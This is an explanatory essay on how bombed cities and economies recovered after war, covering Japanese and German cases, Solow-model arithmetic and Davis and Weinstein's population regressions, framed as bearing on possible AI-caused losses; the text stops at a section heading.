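# How fast cities recover from wartime destruction, and what this implies for losses caused by AI

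## What counts as recovery, and what a war can destroy

In the last months of the Second World War, American bombers destroyed almost half of the buildings in 66 Japanese cities and killed about 300,000 people. *Bones, Bombs, and Break Points*, a 2002 economics paper by Davis and Weinstein, estimates that most of these cities regained their former size relative to the rest of urban Japan in about 15 years. *Legacies of Wartime Destruction*, a review of the field by the political scientist Daniel Smith, notes that later studies found similar recoveries in West Germany and Vietnam, while work on northern Laos and Cambodia found lasting damage.

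Japan in 1945 had lost buildings and machines on an enormous scale, but most of its people were alive and still knew their trades. Its recovery may not show that societies can recover from losses other than the loss of things. This matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because AI could cause more than one kind of loss. An attack on a power grid or a port would destroy things, but other harms might stop courts, professions or trusted sources of fact from working without damaging any buildings.

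### Three kinds of loss

Physical loss is the destruction of produced capital, such as buildings, machines and roads. The raids on Hamburg in July and August 1943 destroyed about half of the city's buildings and killed 40,000 people, less than 3 percent of those at risk, according to Jack Hirshleifer, an economist who surveyed historical disasters for the US Air Force in 1963 and later wrote about them for Econlib. He reports that mainline trains ran again within days, the central bank reopened on the seventh day, and the city regained 80 percent of its former productivity within a few months, by the official American count. Much also survived that photographs of rubble do not show. *Continuity in the Rebuilding of Bombed Cities in Western Europe* (Grebler 1956), a survey based on a tour of 28 cities, found that builders in Hamburg reused the foundations and walls of gutted houses, and that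 cities everywhere kept their old sites partly because the pipes and cables were still in the ground.

Institutional loss is lasting damage to the laws, organisations, offices and habits of cooperation through which a society acts. Hirshleifer's example is Russia under "war communism", the Bolshevik attempt between 1917 and 1921 to run an economy without markets and, in the end, without money. The state seized crops above what it judged farmers needed to live on, and farmers grew less. By 1920 industrial output had fallen to about a fifth of its 1913 level. Civil war explains much of that fall, but by Hirshleifer's account the worst collapse came after the Bolsheviks had won and began abolishing the private trade that had kept the towns fed. In 1921 the government legalised trade and replaced the seizures with a tax. *Can Economies Recover Quickly from Disaster?* (2023), a summary of Hirshleifer's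 work from the Fraser Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that industrial output had risen 75 percent by 1923. That was still little more than a third of the 1913 level. The end of the fighting must have helped too, so the rebound can't all be attributed to the change of rules.

Postwar Germany shows more clearly how economic rules can hold back an economy, apart from physical destruction. The occupying powers kept Hitler's price controls in place after 1945, although the quantity of money had grown more than tenfold. Shops emptied, and townspeople rode trains into the countryside to barter clothes for potatoes. On 20 June 1948 the American authorities introduced a new currency that cut the money supply by 93 percent, and German officials began to lift the controls. Goods reappeared in the shops the next day, though the country had as many ruined factories as before. Large tax cuts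 came at the same time, so nobody can say how much of the later growth was due to the new currency. Hirshleifer wrote in the 1963 study that in collapses of this kind "no obvious destruction of resources may be visible" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2021, in *Quotation of the Day*).

Epistemic loss is lasting damage to what a society knows, can do, or can reliably find out and agree on. The German occupiers of Poland caused such a loss when they closed the country's universities and secondary schools and killed many of its teachers, doctors and scholars. A bricklayer can replace a wall in a week, but training a surgeon takes a decade or more, and only other surgeons can do it. This kind of loss is also the hardest to count, because it doesn't show up in aerial photographs.

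War usually inflicts all three at once, which is one reason why a single figure for "war damage" predicts so little about what follows.

### Relative and absolute recovery

A damaged place achieves relative recovery when it regains its former rank or share compared with undamaged places in the same country. It achieves absolute recovery when it reaches the level it would have had without the damage. A place can recover fully in one sense and not at all in the other.

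In a hypothetical country, one port city produces 10 of the 100 units of annual output. Without a war, the country would produce 200 units a year twenty years later, and the port 20. Instead, bombs destroy half the port in a war that also wrecks the country's banks and courts, so every town grows slowly afterwards. The port rebuilds, and twenty years later it produces 12 of the country's 120 units. Its share is 10 percent, as before, so its relative recovery is complete, but it produces 40 percent less than it would have without the war. Comparing the port only with other towns in the country would miss this loss.

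The port also produces more than it did before the war, 12 units against 10. Passing the prewar level is the loosest of the three tests, and popular accounts of postwar miracles often rely on it. Real cities can pass it and still fail the test of relative recovery. Grebler found that by 1954 the overwhelming majority of destroyed towns in western Europe had at least as many inhabitants as before the war. But West Germany's population had grown from 39 million to 50 million, largely through refugees, and most of its big bombed cities had grown proportionally much less, so their share of the country's population had fallen.

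### How researchers isolate the effect of bombing

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened to a bombed city without the war, so they have to estimate it. The studies discussed in later sections do this in three ways.

The simplest way to measure recovery is to compare places that were bombed more heavily with places that were bombed less. If both groups were growing at similar rates before the war, a gap that opens during the war is evidence of recovery if it later closes and of lasting harm if it doesn't. Smith and two colleagues made this comparison for Tokyo, using aerial photographs to grade the damage in each neighbourhood. Wind drove the fires, so a street that burned could lie next to one that did not, and it is hard to see why the wind would have spread fire mainly to streets with poor prospects.

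But air forces choose their targets. American planners spared Kyoto because of its historical importance. Davis and Weinstein could not rule out that bombers had hit fast-growing cities harder, in which case the later rebound would be prewar growth resuming rather than recovery. They therefore repeated their analysis, controlling for prewar growth. The war may also have affected the less damaged places. Grebler reports that after Bristol was bombed, its shoppers went to Bath, Cheltenham and Taunton for years. Comparing Bristol with Bath in those years would overstate Bristol's loss by including Bath's gain.

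Researchers can get around the problem of chosen targets by using an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how heavily a place was bombed but affects its later fate in no other way. Suppose that cities within range of an airbase received 10 more tonnes of bombs per thousand residents than cities out of range, and that decades later they were 2 percent smaller. If range affected city size only through bombing, each extra tonne per thousand residents made a city 0.2 percent smaller. The researcher doesn't need to know why planners preferred one target to another, because the calculation uses only the differences in bombing that range explains.

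An instrument for bombing is valid only if it affects a city's later size through bombing alone. In Japan, one possible instrument is whether American planes could reach a city, since northern cities such as Sapporo escaped heavy bombing largely because they were out of range. But Davis and Weinstein also found that the four cities with the most reconstruction money per resident were small northern ones that the bombers had never targeted. Range would then affect a city's later size through government money as well as through bombing, and the estimate would mix the two effects. No statistical test can fully rule out such a side channel, so a reader has to judge from the history whether one is likely.

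Comparisons inside one country, with or without an instrument, can measure only relative recovery, because whatever the war did to the whole nation, such as to its currency or government, affects both sides of the comparison and cancels out. To estimate absolute recovery, a researcher needs a comparison from outside the country. There is rarely a single good match for a whole country at war, so researchers usually construct one by blending several undamaged countries, say 60 percent of one and 40 percent of another. They choose the weights so that the blend closely tracks the damaged country in the years before the war. The blend's later path is an estimate of how the country would have developed without the war, and the gap between the two paths is the estimated loss. Economists call this a synthetic control, and it also works for regions.

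A close match before the war may still be luck, and a large war may harm the comparison countries too, through lost trade or an influx of refugees. With only one damaged country, there are also no other cases to average over. A common check is to repeat the comparison for countries that had no war and see how often a gap of the same size appears by chance.

### Mill, the bombing surveys and Iklé

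Economists had noticed fast recovery from war long before aerial bombing. In his 1848 textbook, *The Principles of Political Economy*, John Stuart Mill wrote of "the great rapidity with which countries recover from a state of devastation". He explained that most capital is short-lived. People use up their tools, stocks and materials and make new ones, in peace as in war, and Mill estimated that most of England's wealth, by value, was less than twelve months old. An invading army therefore destroys what the inhabitants would soon have consumed and replaced anyway. They do the same work as they would have done without the war, but live badly in the meantime because they no longer have the old stock to consume. Mill credited this explanation to Thomas Chalmers, a Scottish clergyman and economist.

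Mill's argument requires that the people survive the war and not starve after it, that they keep "the same skill and knowledge which they had before", and that the land and its permanent improvements be intact. He also expected the more durable buildings to survive with little or partial damage, but in Japan incendiary bombs burned those buildings. His argument therefore explains less of the Japanese case than it first seems to, and we need the growth models that economists built a century later to explain the rest. His conditions also leave out money, law and government. Russia in 1920 still had much of what Mill required, but its economy failed.

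Systematic evidence came with the Second World War. The U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey followed the Allied armies into Germany and inspected several hundred factories, cities and areas. Its purpose was to learn how bombing had affected Germany's ability and will to fight, so it recorded damage in great detail but recovery only in its first months. The Survey then turned to Japan. Its report *The Effects of Atomic Bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki* estimated that about 245,000 people were in Hiroshima when the bomb fell, down from a wartime peak of 380,000 because of evacuations. If the bomb killed 80,000 people, the upper figure that Davis and Weinstein give, it killed about a third of those present but only about a fifth of the peak population. The choice of baseline also affects measured recovery, because a study that starts from August 1945 will count every returning evacuee as growth.

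Fred Charles Iklé, a Swiss-born sociologist who later became a senior American defence official, studied bombed cities including Dresden and Nagasaki for his doctorate, according to Plunkett Lake Press' short biography, *Fred Charles Iklé*. Iklé (2014), *Social Impact of Bomb Destruction*, a reissue of his 1958 book, used wartime data from Germany, Japan and elsewhere to work out how a society might function after nuclear attack. His earlier thesis had shown that people returned to ruined cities as soon as they could, and Grebler's observations in 1954 confirmed this. In Cassino, an Italian town reduced to rubble by the fighting, residents came back within weeks to live in caves and cellars among 550,000 mines. Grebler found no bombed town in western Europe that its people had abandoned for good. The lasting changes he found were mostly in West Germany, and he attributed them to defeat and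 partition rather than bombing. Frankfurt gained banks from Berlin and the fur trade from Leipzig, while Kassel, near the new border, lost part of its hinterland.

All these cities had the rest of a country to support them. In *Some Thoughts on the Social Structure After a Bombing Disaster*, Hirshleifer (1955) argued that a nation can support a few destroyed cities, as Germany and Japan had done, but doubted that the United States could support a hundred struck by hydrogen bombs within a short time. He worried that the police, the administration and the financial system would fail just as large numbers of refugees came to depend on them, though he did not expect people to turn savage. He acknowledged that this was guesswork, since nothing on that scale had happened.

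### What a recovery figure leaves out

None of these measures accounts for the dead. When a city regains its population, other people have moved in or been born there. So many people died in Hiroshima that returning residents alone could not have restored its population. In *Place Annihilation*, the geographer Kenneth Hewitt studied the bombed cities from their civilians' point of view, taking as his model Goya's pictures of the old, the children and the destitute in Napoleon's war in Spain. The air raids on Tokyo killed about 100,000 people and destroyed the homes of about 2.5 million. Tokyo grew into one of the largest cities in the world, but Smith points out that the government never set up a programme to compensate the victims of the raids.

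## What economic theory predicts after destruction

Mill's argument does not cover the loss of durable buildings, so economists usually analyze a burned city with the growth model that Robert Solow published in 1956. The model predicts a very different recovery when a city loses buildings than when it loses institutions or know-how.

### The Solow model

In the model, output per worker depends on capital and efficiency:

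y = A·k^α

Here y is what the average worker produces in a year, and k is the capital that worker has to work with, such as buildings, machines and roads. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly output responds to capital. Economists often take it to be about 1/3, so that 1 percent more capital per worker raises output per worker by about a third of a percent. A is efficiency, meaning everything else that lets the same workers and capital produce more, from technical knowledge to honest courts. Economists cannot observe A directly, so they calculate it as the part of output that capital and labour do not explain.

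Because α is below 1, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the one before. Whelan's lecture notes, *The Solow Model* (2021), give the example of a firm with ten workers, which can use ten computers and a few spares but gains little from any more.

Suppose that people save and invest a fixed share of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the workforce grows by 1 percent a year, and technical progress raises output per worker by 2 percent a year. The country must then invest about 8 percent of its capital stock each year to replace worn-out capital, equip new workers and keep up with technical progress. With 300 units of capital and 100 units of output per worker, that is 24 units per worker. If people save 24 percent of their income, they invest just enough, and the country is in its steady state, the growth path to which it returns after a war once savings have rebuilt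 its capital. In the examples below, 100 is the output per worker that the country would have had without the war.

### Losing half the capital

Suppose bombs destroy half the capital and kill nobody. Each worker now has 150 units of capital, and output per worker falls 21 percent, to 100 × (1/2)^(1/3) = 79. Output falls by less than half because all the workers are still there to use the remaining machines.

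The country now saves 24 percent of 79, which is 19. Keeping up a stock of 150 takes only 12, so the other 7 units rebuild capital, which grows almost 5 percent faster than usual in the first year. As capital returns, this surplus shrinks, so recovery is quick at first and slow towards the end. With n for population growth, g for technical progress and δ for depreciation, the gap closes at a yearly rate of about

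(1 − α) × (n + g + δ) = 2/3 × 8 percent = 5.3 percent

At that rate, half the gap closes in about 13 years (0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.053). Groth (2014), in *Transitional dynamics. Barro-style growth regressions*, gets the same result from the same values. The formula is an approximation that works best for small gaps. For a loss this large, the exact solution shows half the lost output recovered after 12 years. A country that saves more has a higher steady state but doesn't return to it any faster, because the saving rate doesn't appear in the formula.

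The thirteen-year half-life is a textbook figure, and estimates from real economies vary a lot. Groth cites an influential estimate that 2 percent of the remaining gap closes each year, which would mean a half-life of 35 years, and others of up to 9 percent, which would mean about 8 years. The 2 percent estimate fits the model only if α is about 3/4. That is too high if capital means only buildings and machines, but Groth notes that it is plausible if capital also includes people's skills.

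### Losing a fifth of efficiency

Now suppose the war leaves every building standing but lowers A by 20 percent, perhaps because courts no longer enforce contracts or experienced managers have fled. Output falls at once to 80. The country saves 24 percent of that, or about 19, but it still needs to invest 24 to maintain its 300 units of capital. Capital therefore falls below its old path, which reduces output and saving further.

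The decline stops when capital is once more three times output, the ratio at which saving covers upkeep. Putting k = 3y into the first equation gives y = A·(3y)^α, and solving for y gives

y = A^(1/(1 − α)) × a constant

With α = 1/3, the exponent is 3/2, and 0.8^(3/2) ≈ 0.72. Output and capital settle about 28 percent below their old paths, even without any physical destruction.

| Output per worker (100 = no war) | Half the capital destroyed | Efficiency down 20 percent |
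|---|---|---|
| At once | 79 | 80 |
| After 13 years | 90 | 76 |
| After 26 years | 95 | 74 |
| In the long run | 100 | 72 |

In the first year, the two countries would be hard to tell apart by output alone. Because technical progress continues in both, the bombed country passes its prewar output per worker after about 7 years and the other after about 14. Popular accounts might then call both countries recovered, although the second never returns to the path it was on.

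The loss lasts because the example holds A 20 percent below its old path. The model leaves out what raises or lowers A, so we can't use it to predict whether damaged institutions will recover. If they do, output will recover too.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes a closed economy, but capital and people can move in and out of real bombed places. Halving the capital stock raises the return on new capital by about 59 percent, which should attract outside lenders and speed up rebuilding. If workers leave, those who stay have more capital each, but the place produces less in total. If refugees arrive, capital per worker falls further.

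The model also counts a damaged factory as a lost one, but a cheap repair, like those to Hamburg's gutted houses, restores far more output than the same money spent on a new building. The model also leaves out the possibility that new equipment is better than what it replaces. Miguel and Roland (2010) point out in *The long-run impact of bombing Vietnam* that in models where newer capital is more productive, a heavily bombed region may eventually overtake a lightly bombed one. These omissions may help to explain why Japan recovered so fast. In the example above, the bombed country's output per worker is still 9 percent short after 15 years. Most Japanese cities had regained their relative size by then, though that is a measure of population, not output per worker.

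A and k are also hard to separate in practice. West Germany is the clearest case. Eichengreen and Ritschl (2008) calculate in *Understanding West German Economic Growth in the 1950s* that West German industry had 13 percent more capacity in 1948 than in 1936, despite the bombing. Yet output per head fell at a rate of almost 50 percent a year between 1944 and 1946. Capital per worker fell by 31 percent in total over those two years, which would lower output by only about 12 percent under the formula above. The rest came from a 69 percent fall in A.

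Much of that fall had physical causes. From mid-1944 the Allies concentrated on railways, power and synthetic fuel, so coal could not reach the factories and working machines stood idle. The destruction of housing also left millions of people stuck in the countryside while factories in the cities were short of workers, according to a VoxEU column on the economic legacy of the war. Once trains ran and people could move, efficiency rebounded by 15 to 20 percent a year between 1946 and 1950, on Eichengreen and Ritschl's figures, so a large fall in A can be temporary.

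Rebuilding capital also explains the growth of the 1950s less well than most textbooks suggest. If a country recovers only by replacing capital, and capital's share of income (α) is 1/3, capital per worker should return to its old path three times as fast as output per worker. In West Germany, output grew by nearly 8 percent a year and capital by only 6 percent. Eichengreen and Ritschl conclude that most of the boom came from efficiency returning to its earlier path.

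### Too poor to rebuild

Recovery from physical loss also requires that people go on saving, and very poor people may be unable to. Economists call the result a poverty trap: people cannot save enough to rebuild, so their income stays low. Miguel and Roland add this possibility to the Solow model by setting a minimum level of consumption per head, c_min, that people need to survive. People save their usual share of output or whatever remains after c_min, whichever is less. When survival takes most of what they produce, next year's capital per head follows from

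(1 + n)·k_next = (1 − δ)·k + A·k^α − c_min

Capital per head stops growing when k_next is no larger than k, which means when

A·k^α ≤ (n + δ)·k + c_min

The left side is output per head. The right side is the investment needed to keep capital per head constant, plus the minimum food and shelter people need. If output doesn't exceed that sum, nothing is left for rebuilding.

In the earlier example of a country without technical progress, upkeep takes 6 percent of capital and people normally save 18 percent of output. Suppose bombs again halve its capital from 300 to 150, so that output falls to 79 and upkeep to 9. If people need 50 to survive, they can still save their usual 18 percent, or 14, and the country recovers. If they need 75, they can save only 4, and capital keeps shrinking. In this second case, the trap begins when capital falls below about 195, so losing a little over a third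 of it would be enough. Faster population growth, faster wear or a higher survival minimum would raise that threshold. Taken literally, the equation implies that capital below the threshold shrinks until none is left, so it is more useful for locating the threshold than for predicting what happens below it.

A single district can stay in the trap only if neither workers nor capital can move between it and other districts. Suppose two districts of equal size each have 300 units of capital per worker, and bombs halve the capital of one. Wages there fall, so workers leave for the other district until capital per worker is 225 in both. Alternatively, investors move capital into the bombed district, where it earns more, with the same result. Since 225 is above the threshold of 195, both districts recover, with equal incomes along the way.

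Whether a study finds recovery can depend on whether workers or capital move. If workers move, a third of them leave the bombed district, so a study of poverty rates would find full recovery while a study of population would find a loss. If capital moves, the district keeps its people and both studies would find recovery.

If bombs halve the capital of both districts, moving people or machines between them does not help. Each district stays at 150 and the whole country falls into the trap, but comparing the two districts would not show this.

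A government can sometimes end a poverty trap even when it covers the whole country. Investors acting separately have no reason to raise a whole district's capital above the threshold, but a government can concentrate enough capital in one district to do so. That district then grows through its own saving, and the government moves the surplus to the next district and repeats the process. This requires enough capital for at least one district and a government able to move it, so it would not work if the war had also destroyed the government. Miguel and Roland then looked for local traps in Vietnam and found none.

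### Jánossy and the skills of the workforce

In the Solow model, output returns to a trend, but the model doesn't explain what sets that trend. The Hungarian economist Ferenc Jánossy thought the skills of the workforce set it. In *The End of the Economic Miracle* (1971), he argued that every postwar "miracle" was a period of reconstruction, which continues after production passes its prewar level and ends only when production is back on its trend.

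According to the economic historian Tamás Vonyó in *Socialist Industrialisation or Post-War Reconstruction?*, Jánossy held that the number and training of a country's workers determine what it can produce in the long run, while the available workplaces limit what it produces now. Normally the workforce and workplaces grow together. After a war, a country may have a hundred trained machinists and only sixty lathes. Each new lathe has a skilled worker ready to use it, so investment brings unusually high returns and growth is fast. Once there are a hundred lathes, growth slows to the rate at which the country trains machinists, however much it invests.

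Marxist economists in Hungary, who believed that investment drove growth, attacked Jánossy's theory when it appeared in the 1960s. Román complained that it offered neither mathematics nor statistical proof. Erdős objected more persuasively that people learn skills by working with new machines, so investment can raise the trend itself. Vonyó replies that this mattered little in Hungary, which imported few machines and had slow technical progress. This reply does not answer the objection for countries that modernised quickly.

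Tarján, in *Jánossy's Trendline Theory in the Light of the New Growth Theory*, credits Jánossy with also predicting the slowdown of the 1970s a decade ahead. The oil shocks would have slowed growth in those years anyway, so one successful forecast is weak support for his theory. When his own country, Hungary, kept growing fast after passing its prewar income, he took this as a new, steeper trend that socialism had made possible. Vonyó's estimates suggest that Hungary was still catching up with its old potential until about 1967. If Jánossy himself could mistake reconstruction for a new trend, others can too. The theory is also hard to test, because nobody can be sure where the trend lies until much later.

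Later economic historians have tested this theory with better data. Vonyó (2008), in *Post-war reconstruction and the Golden Age of economic growth*, studied industrial countries in the 1950s and 1960s and found that reconstruction explains most of the growth in the core Western economies and most of the differences between them. A growing labour force also helped. But the test uses a constant for each country's skills instead of measuring them, so it gives stronger support to the claim that countries return to a trend than to the claim that skills determine the trend. Some researchers still defend the rival explanation that Europe grew because workers moved from farms into industry, including Kelly (2025) in the master's dissertation *The Statistical Underestimation of Structural Modernisation in Europe's Postwar Golden Age*.

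West Germany doesn't fit Jánossy's mechanism neatly either, since its industry had plenty of machines. Vonyó (2014), in *The Wartime Origins of the Wirtschaftswunder*, found that West German industry expanded between 1938 and 1955 entirely by using more labour and capital, and that it took a decade after 1945 to close the postwar gap in productivity. Eastern Europe fits better. The VoxEU column attributes the region's weak recovery partly to factories' loss of owners, managers and skilled workers through murder, expulsion and flight. Communist rule came at the same time, so it is hard to estimate how much each contributed.

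### Why cities grow back, or don't

Cities lose people to other places more easily than countries do, so whether a bombed city regains its share of the population depends on why people lived there to begin with. Davis and Weinstein set out three theories of city size, which make different predictions about what follows a temporary shock, such as bombing that reduces a port's share of its country's urban population from 10 percent to 6 percent.

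Locational fundamentals are lasting advantages of a site, such as a harbour, a river or a plain. If they determine city size, the port returns to 10 percent, because bombs do not remove the harbour and the people and firms that used it have the same reason to be there as before.

The theory of random growth, which goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, predicts no recovery. Each city grows by chance, and its growth next year doesn't depend on its past, so the best forecast is that the port stays at 6 percent. An important point in the theory's favor is that it explains Zipf's law, which says that a country's second-largest city tends to be about half the size of the largest, the third-largest about a third, and so on. Davis and Weinstein note that fundamentals can also explain the law if good natural sites are distributed in the right way.

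Under increasing returns, the outcome depends on the size of the shock. Cities become more productive as they gain people and firms, because workers have more employers to choose from, firms are closer to suppliers and customers, and ideas spread. Productivity (A in the Solow model) therefore falls when a city loses people. High rents and congestion counteract these advantages of size. The balance between these forces can produce multiple equilibria, or more than one stable size for the same city.

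Suppose the port's share is stable at either 10 or 3 percent, with a threshold at 5 percent. If its share falls to 6 percent, enough firms remain to draw the others back, and it returns to 10 percent. At 4 percent, too few firms remain to do this, so more of them leave and the share shrinks to 3 percent. It stays there long after the war, even if the harbour is as good as it was before.

Full recovery from a moderate shock therefore can't distinguish between fundamentals and increasing returns, because both predict it. Davis and Weinstein (2008), in *A Search for Multiple Equilibria in Urban Industrial Structure*, explain that only a shock big enough to push some cities past a threshold can reveal whether one exists. If each city has a single stable size, it returns to that size however large the shock. If there are several stable sizes, the cities that suffered most should settle around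 a different one. To test this across many cities, Davis and Weinstein had to assume that the threshold is the same percentage loss everywhere, so that if a 40 percent loss would push Tokyo past it, it would do the same to Osaka. That is a strong assumption, since a city with a fine harbour can presumably recover from a larger loss than one without.

They also argue that single industries provide a better test than whole cities. A harbour may explain why a million people live in a place, but it hardly explains why they make machinery rather than textiles. If an industry is in a city only because of history and habit, a large enough shock should be able to move it. They found no sign of multiple equilibria in Japan, even for industries.

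### Whether war damages or improves institutions

This analysis assumes that institutions stay the same, but war can change them. Miguel and Roland acknowledge that theory doesn't clearly predict whether they will get better or worse. War lowers productivity (A) and long-run output if it wrecks institutions, and raises both if it improves them. In either case, the long-run effect on output is again larger than the immediate one. A lasting 10 percent rise in A would eventually raise output by 15 percent, so even a country that had lost half its capital would end up better off economically than if there had been no war, though this doesn't account for the people who died.

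For historical examples of such improvement, Miguel and Roland cite Charles Tilly's work on how war helped to build European states. The VoxEU column also suggests that states can use what they learn in wartime after the war ends. By its account, western European governments used their wartime controls over labour and supplies to clear bottlenecks quickly after 1945, and so avoided the shortages and runaway inflation that had followed the First World War. The controls later became an obstacle to lasting growth, and governments had to lift them. Hirshleifer's account of the barter years in Germany is more critical of controls, but both accounts may be right about different years.

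In *The Rise and Decline of Nations* (1982), the economist Mancur Olson argued that defeat and occupation can speed up a country's growth by breaking up its interest groups. As Econlib summarises it, small groups lobby for privileges that help their members and cost everyone else a little. Steelmakers win limits on imported steel, for example, and then tyre makers ask for the same protection. In a stable country, such groups accumulate over decades and growth slows. Olson thought the removal of these groups was why Germany and Japan grew so fast after 1945 while Britain, which had won, did not.

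Sweden is a problem for Olson's theory, because it stayed out of the war, kept its interest groups and still grew well. Olson answered that Swedish unions and employers' federations were so large that they had reason to avoid bad policies, since they would bear much of the losses themselves. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because both slow and fast growth in a country with strong interest groups now fit it.

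Eichengreen and Ritschl checked the claim against West Germany's experience and found little support for it. Before Hitler, interest groups had exerted their power through collective bargaining and the workers' say in management, and both soon returned after the war. New laws in the 1950s strengthened the role of organised business and labour, and drew heavily on legislation from the Nazi period. Eichengreen and Ritschl think this continuity helped the recovery. If they are right, West Germany recovered quickly partly because its institutions survived, so it is a poor example of the benefits of removing them.

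Olson wrote that countries freed of their interest groups "should grow relatively quickly after a free and stable legal order is established", so even on his account the loss of institutions helps only if there is such an order. Losing a steel cartel may be good for growth, but a country that also loses its courts must rebuild them before it meets that condition.

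## Population of bombed cities in Japan and Germany

Davis and Weinstein tested the three theories of city size on 303 Japanese cities, each with more than 30,000 inhabitants in 1925. They used census counts taken every five years from 1925 to 1965, though the war delayed the 1945 census until 1947. The 66 cities that American bombers targeted lost 2.2 million buildings and two-thirds of their productive capacity. Some of the cities lost as much as half their population because people died or fled.

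The damage varied widely enough to compare cities. About 80 percent of the 303 cities, with 37 percent of the urban population, were almost undamaged. In the cities that were bombed, how much burned often depended on luck. In Nagoya, the first raids left burned strips that worked as firebreaks, so later raids could hardly start a large firestorm. The crew that bombed Nagasaki had meant to bomb Kokura, but clouds covered it. Tokyo had by far the most deaths from firebombing, but it lost a typical share of its built-up area, 50.8 percent against a median of 50.9 percent for the targeted cities.

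The bombing was also brief, with the heaviest raids in the last five months of the war, so it comes close to the temporary shock that the theories describe.

### From wartime loss to postwar growth

Davis and Weinstein's model starts from the natural logarithm of a city's share of the population, s. It treats s as the sum of a long-run level, Ω, and a temporary deviation, ε:

s_t = Ω + ε_t

ε_(t+1) = ρ·ε_t + ν_(t+1)

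Here ν is a new shock, such as a bombing campaign, and ρ is the persistence parameter, between 0 and 1. It is the fraction of a shock that remains one period later. If bombing changes a city's log share by ν during the war, ρ·ν of that change is left at the end of the next period. The city's log share has therefore moved since the war by

ρ·ν − ν = (ρ − 1)·ν

A regression of postwar growth on the wartime shock estimates ρ − 1, where ρ is the share of the shock that persists. A coefficient of −1 means that cities have regained everything they lost, while 0 means that the loss is permanent, as the theory of random growth predicts.

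Suppose that bombing cuts a port's share from 10 percent to 7.4 percent, a fall of 30 log points. With a coefficient of −1, the port regains all 30 log points after the war and returns to 10 percent. With a coefficient of −0.5, it regains 15 and reaches 8.6 percent. With a coefficient of 0, it stays at 7.4 percent.

A city's population growth between 1940 and 1947 is an imperfect measure of the shock from bombing, because other things also changed city populations in those years. The naval port of Kure grew by 50 percent between 1925 and 1940 as Japan built up its fleet, then shrank back, partly because of heavy bombing and partly because Japan no longer needed warships. Davis and Weinstein dropped Kure from their later study for this reason. Counting errors can also distort the measure. If census takers missed a tenth of a city's residents in 1947, the city would seem to have shrunk during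 the war and recovered afterwards, even if its population had not changed.

Davis and Weinstein used deaths per resident and buildings destroyed per resident as instruments for wartime population growth, to isolate the part of each city's population change that bombing caused. They first estimated how much wartime growth these two measures predicted, then related postwar growth to that predicted part alone. One more building destroyed for every ten residents lowered a city's wartime growth by about 23 percentage points, while deaths had no clear separate effect. Together, the two measures explained 41 percent of the variation in wartime growth.

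The method assumes that damage affected later growth only through the wartime loss of people. This may not be quite true, since fire also cleared land for new building. But any growth due to cleared land would still be part of a city's recovery from bombing, so the assumption matters more for the exact value of ρ than for whether cities recovered.

### How complete the Japanese recovery was

Davis and Weinstein estimated a coefficient of −1.048 for growth between 1947 and 1960, which means that the typical bombed city had fully regained its relative size by 1960. The often-quoted figure of 15 years comes from this estimate. But when they controlled for each city's growth between 1925 and 1940, the coefficient shrank to −0.759. On that estimate, the port in the example would have been back to 9.3 percent by 1960, with about a quarter of its loss still to recover. When they kept the control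 and extended the period to 1965, the coefficient was −1.027, which again means full recovery.

Full recovery within 20 years is thus the best estimate, but the 95 percent confidence interval for the 1965 figure is wide, from about −0.71 to −1.35, so a quarter of the loss could still have remained. All three estimates are many standard errors away from zero, which rules out random growth.

Davis and Weinstein compared the population density of 39 Japanese regions in 1998 with estimates for earlier centuries to choose between fundamentals and increasing returns. The correlation with 1600 was 0.76, although the population had since grown tenfold and moved from farms into industry. Even the density of archaeological sites from around the time of Christ had a correlation of 0.67 with modern population. People seem to have chosen the same plains and coasts under very different economies. An early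 start could also explain this, if people kept moving to where others already lived, but few of the modern benefits of large cities existed in a society of early farmers.

The same record shows that the regions around ports such as Osaka and Yokohama lost population share in the centuries after the 1630s, when Japan's rulers closed the country to almost all foreign trade. The closure made harbour sites less valuable for a long time, whereas the bombing of 1945 destroyed buildings but left people's reasons for living near the sea unchanged. Davis and Weinstein think this is why the bombing's effects faded. They give increasing returns a smaller role, as an explanation of why population became much more concentrated in the largest regions after industrialisation.

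### People who came home and people who could not

The cities may, however, have regained their populations simply because residents returned home. In the 144 cities with any recorded casualties, the dead and missing averaged only about 1 percent of the population. Most of the wartime population loss came from people moving away after their houses burned. If they returned for family and friends, the recovery is little evidence of whether advantages of location, such as a harbour, draw people back, or of how a city would recover from a disaster that killed its residents.

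Davis and Weinstein find that Hiroshima and Nagasaki both returned to their prewar growth trends, though Hiroshima took about 50 percent longer than a typical city. By their figures, which they consider too low, the atomic bombs immediately killed 20.8 percent of Hiroshima's people and 8.5 percent of Nagasaki's, so neither city could regain its population through returning residents alone. People also had reasons to move elsewhere. The two cities were only the eighth and twelfth largest in Japan, there were others of similar size nearby, and many Japanese feared radiation and discriminated against the survivors.

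This is a good reply, but it rests on two cities and on a reading of their population curves rather than a statistical test. Many of the people added to Hiroshima's population after August 1945 were returning evacuees. We also can't tell from city totals whether people resettled the flattened centre or spread out around it. The two cities do show that newcomers can replace the dead when the rest of the country has people who can move there.

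Population losses from the First World War, by contrast, persisted in German municipalities. *Gibrat's Law for Cities* (Ciccone 2021) compares municipalities by how many men born there died as soldiers. Most of these places lost people but not buildings. Municipalities with more military deaths had fewer men just after the war, and the gap remained in 1933. Outside the most agricultural municipalities, it lasted beyond 1933. By 1950 there was a similar shortfall in the numbers of women and households.

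Random growth theory predicts that population losses are permanent, which fits the German municipalities Ciccone studied but not Japan's bombed cities. A plausible reason is the difference in who survived. A family burned out of its home in Osaka could return to the city and often had relatives and work there, while nobody had a comparable reason to move to a German town because its young men had died at Verdun. Hiroshima shows that a city can regain its population after mass death, but Ciccone's results are a reason not to assume that this is usual.

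### Reconstruction money

Davis and Weinstein found that reconstruction money from the Japanese and American governments explained little of the recovery. A city that received one standard deviation more per resident was 2.2 percent larger in 1960. Tokyo, Osaka, Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which suffered most, grew by between 55 and 96 percent from 1947 to 1960, and the money accounted for less than one percentage point of that growth. By 1965 the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The sums were small, and rural prefectures received more for each destroyed building than urban ones, consistent with Japan's usual practice of subsidising the countryside.

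These figures cover only money that governments directed to particular places, not food aid, income support or industrial subsidies, which did not depend on location. If such programmes helped every city to rebuild, a comparison between cities would not show it. The recovery may therefore have needed a state that could feed people and finance industry, even though it did not come from favouring the bombed cities over others.

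### Whether the industries came back

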